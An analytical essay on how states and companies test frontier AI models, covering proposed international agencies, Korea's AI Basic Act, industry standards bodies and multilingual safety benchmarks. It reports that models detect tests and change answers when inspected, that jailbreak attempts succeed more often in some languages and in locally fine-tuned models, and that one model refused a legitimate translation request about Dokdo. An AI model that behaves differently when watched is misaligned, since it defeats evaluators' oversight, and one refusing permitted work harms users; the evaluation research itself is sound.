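The United Nations held its first meeting of all members dedicated to AI governance in July 2026, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the organizers had spent six months on consultations and received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Broad participation can therefore change what gets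 discussed as well as slow things down, because a country with no testers of its own has good reason to want some before it discusses safety thresholds.

Fort would use all three routes at once. The Seoul signatories could draft a standard quickly, then submit it to ISO and IEC to gain legitimacy. But countries that first see the text when it is nearly finished may feel they are being asked to sign it without much say in what it contains.

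### An international testing body

Some proposals go well beyond cooperation between institutes. Belfield wants an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to write common safeguards, monitor whether countries and companies follow them, and spread the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the Network in five stages, starting with the institutes testing models and agreeing on best practice and ending with inspections of data centers. With a first guide finished in 2026, the Network is somewhere in the second stage. To enforce the system, Belfield would bar countries without a certified regime for regulating advanced AI from importing the most advanced chips.

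Other designs differ in who does the testing. In the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, officials of a new international body would run the tests at its facilities or in monitored data centers. Member states would get access to models they did not train only if the owner agreed. A 2023 proposal that Belfield discusses would have an agency certify each country's oversight instead of inspecting companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for a mechanism open to participants worldwide, with joint cross-border testing platforms.

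Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also wants an international forum like the IAEA, with access to models and markets as leverage. But The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind want the United States in charge. PYMNTS reports that technology leaders have proposed a US-led coalition without China. That coalition might be useful, but it would not be much like the IAEA, whose members include both the United States and China.

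A deeper problem with the nuclear comparison is that nuclear inspectors measure a physical quantity, and AI testers have no equivalent unit. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb, and inspectors can weigh what is in a store and compare it with the records. AI testers are still working out basic questions, such as how to test a whole product and not just the model inside it. Unlike plutonium, a model can also change its behaviour when it is inspected. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that leading models detect tests with an accuracy of up to 80 percent and adjust their answers when they do. The commentary on the draft treaty warns that results could change even if the model does not, because a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on a critical test.

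Belfield replies that although a model may be intangible, training one takes physical equipment that inspectors could monitor, much as they monitor the centrifuges that enrich uranium. By 2030, the largest training runs could need 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips. But by counting chips, inspectors would learn only how much computing went into a model, which is a rough guide to what it can do. Belfield concedes that the plan would be less attractive if developers found much more efficient methods or could spread training over many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds that proposals of this kind depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters on the chips and cryptographic proof that a company trained a model within the rules.

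Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy these models in ways that outsiders can audit. An auditor can check whether a company followed a procedure without having a unit for measuring danger, but this check doesn't establish whether the procedure made the model safe.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports another common criticism, that countries disagree about the risks of AI, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima produced a unified response. Belfield expects the tests to provide the missing evidence about those risks. This reasoning is a bit circular if states won't trust the tests until there is an international agency, but the national institutes can at least start producing evidence without one.

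The IAEA also began modestly, with safeguards guidelines that at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors. An AI agency could start now by maintaining common methods and comparing the institutes' results. If it tried to certify models as safe, it would be promising something nobody yet knows how to measure.

### When a country stops sharing

People who want national control reply that sharing works only while everyone who holds the models and tools is willing to share. They can point to June 2026, when the Trump administration forced Anthropic's latest models offline to comply with export controls. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. According to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*, French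 President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the reaction "strictly nationalist".

That same month, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other nations access to advanced American models, as techpartner.news reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The scheme might well help foreign testers, but it would also confirm their dependence on the United States, which could presumably remove countries from the list of partners.

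The United States has already pulled back from joint testing, but it has continued to write guidance with the Network's other members. It did not take part in the Network's third exercise, in July 2025, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* still lists it among the ten members and presents the practices they agreed on. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* therefore goes a little far in calling the Network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal".

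Guidance is easier to keep sharing and hard to take back. A government can cut off access to a model overnight or stop passing on its results, but others can keep using a published method or a copy of open-source code. If Britain abandoned Inspect, Korea could keep using its copy. The desire for national control is therefore a weak reason to reject common methods, but a much stronger reason not to divide the work between countries. A country that leaves biology testing entirely to a partner has no biology testers if the partner stops cooperating, and it can't train a team in a few weeks. It could protect itself by employing a few people who can run the partner's tests, which would cost more than relying on the partner but much less than designing every test at home.

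## The case that national testing serves industry or changes little

Supporters of national tests and supporters of shared tests disagree about who should do the testing, but both expect it to make AI safer. Skeptics doubt that, for reasons that partly conflict. Some think national tests and rules burden companies and favor local suppliers. Others think governments design them to have no effect. Still others expect the companies with the strongest models to write the tests, whatever governments in Seoul or London decide.

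### Burden and protection

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* details the burdens of Korea's AI Basic Act. The Washington think tank published it before the act took effect. ITIF likes the act's national strategy and most of its support for industry. But it thinks the definition of an AI system is so broad that it could cover a statistical model in a spreadsheet, and that the compute threshold is a poor guide to risk. It also objects that companies whose systems could seriously affect people's safety or rights must write assessments and reports rather than show that the systems work safely.

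ITIF comes closest to alleging protectionism when it objects to Article 36, which requires foreign companies to appoint an agent in Korea if their revenue or number of users passes a certain level. ITIF would base stricter oversight on what a system does, regardless of who provides it or from where. The complaint is fairly modest, because appointing an agent is much easier than passing a test and Korean authorities can already reach Korean companies without one. ITIF's other complaint about favoritism is that the act gives small firms priority for support, which could also hurt large Korean companies.

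The American testing center, which is tasked with resisting foreign rules, backs the broader complaint, as do the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that none of the three leaders wants a patchwork of states or "rival national regimes" to set the terms.

A localized test could also favor domestic suppliers without mentioning nationality. A Korean developer probably has more Korean data than an American one and would do better on questions about jeonse fraud. If the American model would help someone cheat a tenant, the result is fair, even if it benefits the Korean company. Foreign developers would have better grounds for suspicion if testers kept their criteria vague or excused the same failure in a Korean model. Korea has a conflict of interest because its science ministry promotes Korean AI, writes the detailed rules under the act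 and oversees the institute that tests the models. The institute could reduce some of this suspicion by publishing its methods and letting a foreign institute repeat a few of its tests.

If the act is meant to protect Korean industry, many Korean companies don't see the benefit. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) cites a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI startups in which 98 percent did not feel ready to comply. The government had published a revised draft of the detailed rules only weeks earlier, so the survey probably measured confusion about the rules as much as the cost of complying. Still, any set of rules is harder for small firms without lawyers to follow than for large firms, and the large firms that benefit may be American.

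ITIF's own proposals are the best reply to the objection that national testing is a burden. It wants Korea's AI Safety Institute to test models deployed in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish the findings. It also wants Korea's national metrology institute to design tests of whether systems meet measurable safety goals. ITIF therefore objects to paperwork and thresholds, and its remedy includes more national testing. The plan's weakness is that the institute would test models only after release, which is too late to prevent much harm from an open-weight model.

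### An act without bite

Min, a privacy lawyer, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same act in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP. Min examined the draft rules of September 2025 and called the act's regulatory functions "largely symbolic".

Min points to low fines, a high compute threshold and a grace period during which companies pay no fines. The ministry could have added new uses of AI to the act's list of high-risk systems, but chose not to. A company that uses another developer's AI need not take separate measures if the developer has already met its obligations. Min also cites the rule that foreign companies must appoint an agent only if they have annual revenue above 1 trillion won, AI revenue above 10 billion won or more than a million Korean users. Min thinks these thresholds exempt nearly all foreign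 companies, though ITIF thinks they single foreign companies out.

Min's claim that the government "carefully engineered" the act to be empty is weaker. Lee's account suggests a more ordinary explanation. The ministry missed its own deadline for the draft rules by more than two months, businesses asked for more time, and a lawmaker proposed delaying the act until January 2029. ITIF also wanted a grace period. If the government gave in to such requests, it may care more about industry than enforcement, but that doesn't mean it planned an empty act from the start.

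Korea's motives are less clear than its priorities, which show in its budget. ITIF puts the government's AI budget for 2026 at 10.1 trillion won, more than three times the previous year's. The safety institute's 8.9 billion won is less than a thousandth of that. Lee adds that Korean lawmakers boast that 80 to 90 percent of the act is about promoting industry.

Other laws can still protect people when an AI law is weak. Min expects Korea's privacy law, which has a strong enforcement agency, to do most of the real regulating. Lee gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones. The AI Basic Act would require little more than a label on such images, but another Korean law provides for up to five years in prison for people who make them intending to distribute them.

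Min's criticism is also about duties and fines, which the institute doesn't need for testing. The institute opened a month before the National Assembly passed the act, and its staff learn from every test they run, whether or not anyone pays a fine. A later government could pass stricter rules fairly quickly, but it couldn't create experienced testers by law. Britain's institute has built up its skills without any legal powers.

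This reply depends on the testers staying. Korea's institute has only six technical evaluators, so it would lose a third of them if two resigned. The American center has already lost directors and has discontinued reports. A testing body can outlast a weak law only if it keeps its funding and is free to publish.

### How to tell a burden from a symbol

The burden objection and the symbolic objection conflict, because an act that hardly binds anyone can't be a heavy burden. Both can still be partly right if companies spend a lot of money on paperwork and leave their models unchanged. ITIF and Lee both worry about this, although ITIF wants lighter rules and Lee wants higher fines. Lee writes that the required documents contain a lot about process but do little to ensure that the resulting systems are safe.

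Some evidence would help to decide between the objections:

| What to look at | If the rules are a burden | If the rules are symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance | High, and it continues every year | Low after the first year |
| Foreign AI products | Companies delay them in Korea or leave them out | Companies release them as they do elsewhere |
| Models and safeguards | Companies change them to meet Korean rules | Companies change nothing |
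| End of the grace period | The ministry issues orders and fines | The ministry extends the period or brings no cases |

A useful way to test the charge of protectionism is to compare how much Korean and foreign companies of similar size spend, how long they wait for a decision, and what happens to them after the same failure. High costs alone would not prove protectionism, because the rules could be equally expensive for everyone.

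The grace period runs until at least January 2027, so the last row is still blank. Lee considers a further extension one of the main things to watch. The institute could help fill in the row on models and safeguards by publishing, after a suitable delay, what it told each company and what the company changed. Without that, it will be hard to tell a useful test from one whose results went unused.

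### When companies write the tests

김's September 2026 article on how those with the technology make the rules gives a practical reason to expect companies to take the lead. New abilities appear first in the companies' laboratories. When existing tests don't cover an ability, the developer is usually the first in a position to decide what to test and how to measure it. OpenAI, for instance, recently tested a new model's hacking skills and tightened its internal security accordingly. A national institute that sees the model a few weeks before release, if at all, will find it hard to avoid starting from the developer's list of dangers.

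Companies began turning this advantage into plans for joint standards in mid-2026. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body funded mostly by industry. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calls for a board that includes independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as "Frontier-class", so it wouldn't need a compute threshold. It would test those models for hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards, and might update the tests every three months.

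Under this plan, developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. The rules could apply to models from any country, so a Korean company with a strong enough model could face a foreign test written largely by its competitors, which is roughly what American companies fear from other countries.

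Hassabis took the idea from FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, endorsed the proposal, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked for more in June. He wanted AI regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release.

The government's part has shrunk since then. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that within days of Hassabis's essay the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. According to reporting by The Information, summarized in 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House then drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. Officials then reportedly told Google, OpenAI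 and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

The three companies' response is a planned standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work in mid-September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the companies would set it up "without government oversight".

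According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier safety promises, and certify auditors. Its planners haven't decided whether it should also test models itself. Some planners think the American government's center has too few resources for the growing number of tests, but they haven't agreed how to divide the work with it. They don't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though SAFA could add them if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

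SAFA is separate from the voluntary framework that six companies signed with President Trump at the end of September. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to make the agreement binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten more principles, which a British-American foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes them as commitments to a "human-centred approach", which is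 much less specific than a test that a model could fail.

The problem with company standards is that nobody outside the companies has to check them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, but SAFA as planned would copy FINRA's industry self-regulation without the government supervision. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies haven't said what SAFA could do to a member that broke the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors will expect a return even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

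Companies can answer that they are starting to give some outsiders more access than governments get. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access to Anthropic similar to that of its employees. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Britain's institute, the best-funded national one, learns nothing from companies about training, so a private tester may already have better access.

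But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. Amodei wants governments to require the same of other developers, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed legislation covering testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Hassabis expects companies to help write the tests only at the beginning. Later, the standards body should have tests that the companies haven't seen. People outside the companies will have to write those tests, and the national institutes already employ some of the few who can.

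## Do local tests find failures that shared tests miss?

Kim Myung-joo's argument for Korean tests depends on whether they find failures that a good shared test would miss. Several research groups, two of which included staff from national institutes, have compared how models behave across languages and countries. Nearly all found gaps. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may well help when asked in Korean.

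Such a gap can have three causes. The developer may have done less safety training in that language, in which case a translated test will find the problem. The harm may exist in only one country, so nobody elsewhere thinks to test for it. Or the scoring may be wrong, and the model may be equally safe in both languages. Only the second cause gives a country a strong reason to write its own questions.

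### The same questions in ten languages

The Network's joint testing exercise of February 2025 is the best evidence on the first cause. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members put the same questions to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

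The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards). Members translated them from English, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Some languages, including Cantonese and Farsi, were tested with only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests, and an automated judge scored the answers. People who knew each language then scored them again, and where the scores differed, the human score counted.

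An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7 percent, but Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which. In most languages, the models did slightly worse than in English, with scores within about 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. They also did worse in Japanese and Mandarin, although developers have plenty of text in both. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of them.

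English was not always the safest language. On privacy, English did worse than the best non-English language, by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other.

When asked in English about a neighbor who makes unlicensed firearms, a model advised avoiding the neighbor and telling the authorities. In Farsi, it gave similar advice but also suggested talking to the neighbor directly. The Canadian team that scored the Farsi answers found that in 21 of 496 cases, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one wasn't.

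Translation also caused problems. A prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense to the Canadian who scored the Cantonese answers, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The models also rarely answered in Cantonese. One replied to half of the prompts entirely in English, so its Cantonese score is weak evidence of how it behaves in Cantonese.

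Even with these flaws, a shared test found the gap. The members needed Farsi and Korean speakers to check the translations and score the answers, but they didn't need separate tests for those languages.

### How far to trust automated judges

The automated judge disagreed with the human scorers most often in Japanese (18.9 percent of answers), followed by Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). In the other four languages, they disagreed on 5 percent of answers or less. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, singled out Telugu and Farsi and suggested that the problem was worst where training data is scarce. The Japanese result doesn't fit that explanation. The Japanese scorers may have been stricter, but it is hard to tell because different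 people scored each language, often with little cross-checking.

The disagreement in Japanese is larger than the typical gap between languages, so the Network could not have told from the automated judge alone whether Japanese answers were less safe or just harder for the judge to score.

The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair, the model mentioned legal and ethical considerations and explained what the test would need. The judge passed the answer as factual, but the human scorer thought it encouraged the act. In another case, a model wrote a ballad about a gunslinger who defends a town with illegal ammunition. The judge accepted the English version, whose hero was named Caleb, but rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan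 name, for endorsing illegal weapons.

The choice of scoring rule can matter even more than the choice of judge. Kim, An and colleagues (2026), in *KSAFE-MM*, tested 12 models on Korean questions with images, using two automated judges. On the Korea-specific questions, the average failure rate was 30.9 percent when an answer counted as harmful if either judge objected, and 13.8 percent when both had to object. The order of the models changed much less than the rates, so the rule matters less to a buyer who only wants to know which model is safest. But if a government set a maximum failure rate of 20 percent, the average model would fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

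A fairly easy way to improve an automated judge is to give it a reference answer. In *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025), three people and GPT-4 rated answers to sensitive Japanese questions. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.51 with the human average, and at 0.67 when it was given a reference answer written by a person. That is close to the human raters' correlations with one another, which were between 0.67 and 0.70. The Network has also changed its methods. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later joint exercise that used two automated judges and had people check both.

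### When a failure to answer counts as safe

A score can mislead even if the judge makes no mistakes. In the joint exercise, some French answers passed only because the model had misunderstood a request. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how often this happens. Its localized tests include 450 jailbreaking prompts and 100 everyday scenarios for each of ten countries. AI models drafted the questions, and two native speakers per country chose among them. The study tested ten leading models and 27 local models, each built for a particular country's language.

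They use two measures for the jailbreaking prompts. The *attack success rate* is the percentage of answers that give harmful information or at least partial guidance. The *neutral-safe rate* is the percentage that do no harm because they are irrelevant or incoherent. The remaining answers are proper refusals, in which the model recognizes what the user wants and declines.

Many local models gave neutral-safe answers, meaning irrelevant or incoherent ones, while the leading models almost never did. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's failure to give a coherent answer rather than its refusal of harmful requests. CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, had an attack success rate of only 8.0 percent, compared with 52.9 percent for GPT-5.4 on the French questions. However, 62.9 percent of CroissantLLM's answers were neutral-safe, and only 29.1 percent were proper refusals.

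Across the 27 local models, the rates of successful attacks and useless answers had a correlation of −0.81, meaning that models with fewer successful attacks tended to give more useless answers. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that several of these models seemed safe only because they failed to produce a real answer. They concede that the correlation partly results from how the rates are defined. The two rates and the share of proper refusals add up to 100 percent, so a rise in one must lower at least one of the others. If no model ever refused properly, the correlation would be exactly −1, whatever the reason for the useless answers.

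The breakdown for individual models is therefore better evidence than the correlation. Seven local models had attack success rates below 35 percent, and four of them gave more useless answers than proper refusals. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, was an exception, with proper refusals 63.7 percent of the time and useless answers 1.6 percent of the time. A government that tests its own country's models should publish both rates. Otherwise it may credit a developer with making a safe model when the model barely understood the questions.

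### Harms that exist in one country

A translated test can miss local crimes such as jeonse fraud in Korea. Suppose an English test asks a model to help with a rental scam. The test writer probably has in mind someone who advertises an apartment they don't own and disappears with the first month's rent. A good translator turns this into natural Korean, the model refuses, and the tester records the model as safe on rental fraud in Korean.

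In a jeonse fraud, the landlord may own the apartment but hide that a lender has a prior claim on it, so the tenant may never recover the deposit. One of Choi and colleagues' questions is about this. A test's author, translator or scorer who doesn't know how much depends on the paperwork may not recognize that a question about it involves a scam. Jeonse fraud also appears among Kim and colleagues' topics on self-harm, because some victims have killed themselves. A test of whether a model helps criminals would not measure how it responds to a desperate tenant.

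Local tests can clearly cover harms that translated tests leave out, but the numerical evidence that models do worse on those harms is weaker.

| Study | What changes | Failure rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | From US questions in English to Korean questions in Korean | 34.5% → 52.8% | +18.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | From English questions to culturally adapted Korean ones | 29.4% → 38.2% | +8.8 |
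| Kim and colleagues | From plain Korean translations to culturally adapted ones | 37.4% → 40.1% | +2.7 |
| Choi and colleagues | From kinds of harm found everywhere to country-specific ones | 44.2% → 45.3% | +1.1 |

The failure rate rises only a little when the questions become more local, but a lot when the language changes too. This suggests that weak safety training in a language matters more than unfamiliar harms, though the rows come from different questions and models.

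In the first row, attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded slightly less often than attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 on the US questions (3.1 against 4.0 percent), but more than five times as often on the Korean questions (38.9 against 7.1 percent). Anyone who chose between them for use in Korea based only on the English results would have picked the more vulnerable model. Choi and colleagues used one language per country, however, so they cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the country.

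XL-SafetyBench, in the last row, is the closest anyone has come to directly comparing shared and local tests. Half of its kinds of harm are the same for all ten countries, and the other half are each specific to one country. All ten leading models rank in the same order on both halves, so a buyer would choose the same model from either set of scores.

This comparison may understate the value of local tests, for two reasons. First, the questions about shared harms also mention local banks, apps and laws, so they are better than translations. Second, Choi and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on one of three other models. If models handle local harms better or worse than shared ones, this selection could hide some of the difference.

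Kim and colleagues' own results are just as mixed. Of the 14,135 samples in their dataset, 12,485 concern Korean topics drawn from a list of social issues and a large online forum. The rest are adapted from a general English-language test, in which only 8 to 10 percent of the questions had any cultural content to adapt. Nine of the 12 models failed less often on the Korean topics than on the adapted general questions. Kim and colleagues warn against attributing this to culture, because the two parts also differ in images and wording.

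They also built a Japanese pilot with 1,100 questions and tried it on seven open-weight models. The failure rates were close to the Korean ones, and the models ranked in nearly the same order. Google's Gemini checked a sample of the Japanese questions, which is a weak check for a test meant to capture what outsiders miss.

AnswerCarefully gives a rough idea of how many everyday risks are local. Suzuki and colleagues had people write 1,800 questions and answers for Japan without telling them to include anything specific to Japan, and 27 percent of the questions had culture-specific content. One was a request for well-paid *yami-baito*, shady part-time jobs that can draw people into crime. The Network used 48 prompts from this set in its joint exercise, so a test written for one country can become part of a shared one.

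The stronger case for local tests comes from XL-SafetyBench's everyday scenarios, in which a user with no bad intentions is about to break a local custom or law and mentions the sensitive point only in passing. When Choi and colleagues asked about that point directly, the leading models recognized it 83.2 percent of the time. When they buried it in a longer request, the figure fell to 49.9 percent. The models often failed to bring up customs they could identify when asked.

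Many of these mistakes, such as suggesting red ink for name tags in Korea, would only embarrass someone. But one category covers laws, such as those on blasphemy, insulting a monarch and photography, and the models missed the problem in about 44 percent of those scenarios. A tourist who followed such advice could be arrested. Among the seven leading models without open weights, Choi and colleagues also found no significant correlation between resistance to jailbreaking and performance here.

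### Whether homegrown models do better

Some governments hope to avoid these problems with "sovereign" models, which domestic institutions build with local data as an alternative to the dominant foreign ones. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models serve their own users better. They compared ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian, using questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams.

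China's Qwen2-72B did best on the Chinese questions, answering 85.3 percent correctly. Local models had no such advantage elsewhere. GPT-4o answered 87.6 percent of the Korean questions correctly, compared with 71.7 percent for HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver. On the Thai questions, GPT-4o scored 72.7 percent and the Thai model Typhoon scored 45.8 percent.

The Thai comparison isn't quite fair, since Typhoon is a small model. A fairer comparison is with Llama 3 8B, the American model its developers started from, which scored 47.1 percent. But native speakers rated Typhoon's Thai 3 out of 5 for fluency and Llama's 1. The local training seems to have improved the model's Thai without teaching it more about Thailand. The ratings are rough, though, because there were only 15 raters for six languages.

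Local training may also have weakened the safeguards. Chae and colleagues made 750 jailbreaking attempts on each of several small models. The attempts succeeded 15.6 percent of the time against Llama 3 8B, and roughly two to three times as often against Typhoon and a Nordic model, which were both built from it. These attacks came from a general set, so a country with its own model may need ordinary safety tests at least as much as local ones.

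XL-SafetyBench found a similar pattern in newer models. EXAONE, the best of the three Korean models tested on the everyday scenarios, detected the sensitive detail in 30 percent of them, compared with 89 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A government can't assume that a model has better knowledge of the country just because a domestic company built it.

### Whether a local result has changed a decision

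None of these studies reports that a local result stopped a release, changed a purchase or led a government to restrict a model. The Network's exercise was very unlikely to have any of these effects, because its summary warns readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release, and the full report doesn't identify which model got which score. That makes sense for an exercise about methods, but a buyer in Nairobi can't tell from the report which of the two models to avoid in Kiswahili, where their scores differed by up to 31 points in some categories.

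Local data has changed how developers train a model, which may be more useful. Suzuki and colleagues added AnswerCarefully's questions and reference answers to a Japanese model's training data. In the most successful version, harmful answers to a separate set of test questions fell from 44.5 to 15.3 percent, with no loss of general usefulness. *LLM-jp* (2024), which describes the Japanese project behind that model, reports that the developers had already trained it on the dataset's first version.

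Much of the improvement may come from ordinary safety training that happened to be in Japanese rather than from local knowledge, since nearly three-quarters of the questions have nothing particularly Japanese about them. Nobody seems to have compared a copy of the model trained on translated questions with one trained on local questions. Another limitation is that an automated judge did the scoring, though it had the reference answers to help.

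Even so, local tests are probably most useful at the moment for finding specific failures. Shared tests already give buyers a decent ranking of models if they cover the buyer's language, but a developer who wants to fix a model needs to know what it gets wrong. Knowing that it fails on jeonse fraud is more helpful than knowing that its failure rate is slightly higher.

### Contested political content

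Some local tests also cover political questions on which countries disagree about the right answer. Kim and colleagues include a category for political and religious neutrality, whose topics include translating, spreading and supporting Japanese far-right claims that Dokdo belongs to Japan. Korea controls these islets, which Japan also claims. A Japanese institute could easily write the opposite question, and a model that always took one side would then be rated safe in one country and unsafe in the other.

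In another of their examples, a model wrongly linked North Korea to the May 18 Democratic Uprising of 1980. Testers in any country can mark that as an error by checking the historical evidence. Whether Dokdo *should* belong to Korea is a different sort of question, and a safety score is a poor way to settle it.

The scores in this category are also hard to interpret. The 12 models failed between 64 and 99 percent of the time on the general questions, but between 7 and 42 percent of the time on the Korean topics. The difference probably has more to do with the wording of the questions and what the judges counted as incitement than with the models being so much more neutral about Korean politics.

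Penalizing political answers can also make a model less useful. When Kim and colleagues asked models to translate remarks about Dokdo and explain why they were controversial, one refused on the grounds that answering could cause an international conflict. A student or journalist could have a good reason to make the same request.

AnswerCarefully takes a more sensible approach. Its reference answers on sensitive topics present several viewpoints without taking a position, except to oppose discrimination and support human rights and democracy. Suzuki and colleagues plan a separate category for questions where the appropriate answer or the official view differs between countries.

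Contested opinions should stay out of the safety score. Otherwise any government could call its own position "safety", and China's required content tests show that this is a real risk. Britain's institute avoids the problem by not addressing questions of speech. An institute that wants to test how models handle contested opinions could ask the same question about Dokdo in Korean, Japanese and English, and report whether the model describes both countries' claims accurately in each language. A joint test by Korean and Japanese institutes would be better, because a Korean institute alone would have trouble convincing people in Japan that it had scored the answers fairly.

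### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether local tests are worth their cost, several institutes would have to test the same models with four kinds of questions: good shared questions in English; careful translations of them; versions with local names, companies and laws; and questions about harms with no real equivalent abroad, such as jeonse fraud. They would also ask the last kind in English, with the local terms explained, to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the harm. They would have to keep questions that every model handles well, since dropping them would distort the comparison.

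At least two native speakers would score each answer without knowing which model produced it. A foreign expert and an automated judge would score the same answers separately, which would show how many local failures each of them misses. Irrelevant answers would get their own category.

The test would need about 1,100 independent questions of each kind to distinguish reliably between failure rates of 20 and 25 percent. Detecting a difference as small as the 1.1 points in XL-SafetyBench would take more than 30,000, but few governments would change a decision over a gap that small.

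The researchers would use each model's answers to the other three kinds of question to predict how often it would fail on the fourth, before looking at its answers to that kind. Accurate predictions would mean that the shared test had already captured most of the risk. If the predictions were far off, especially if the models ranked differently than predicted, that would support Kim Myung-joo's argument, which still lacks such evidence.

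In the last step, a real buyer, such as a ministry that wants a chatbot for tenants, would choose a model based on the shared results and record its choice. It would then see the local results and could change its mind. Developers would get the results in the same two stages and report what they fixed after each. If the local results rarely changed a purchase or led to a fix, governments would do better to spend the money on translators and human scorers for the shared tests.

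## Can a state test models that are built abroad?

Good test questions are useful only if testers can put them to the model, preferably before its release. The strongest models belong to companies in the United States. Britain has tested these models for years because their developers agreed to it. Korea has tested dozens of models, but only after release. Even the American government asks these companies for access rather than requiring it.

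### What a useful test needs

IAPS's 2024 *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* recommends that outside testers get enough access, independence, expertise and resources to examine a model properly. Testers also need time and a secure place to run tests of dangerous capabilities.

How much access testers need depends on what they are testing. To measure capability, they need a version with the safeguards switched off, and for a closed model only the developer can provide that. To test the safeguards, they need the version the public will get.

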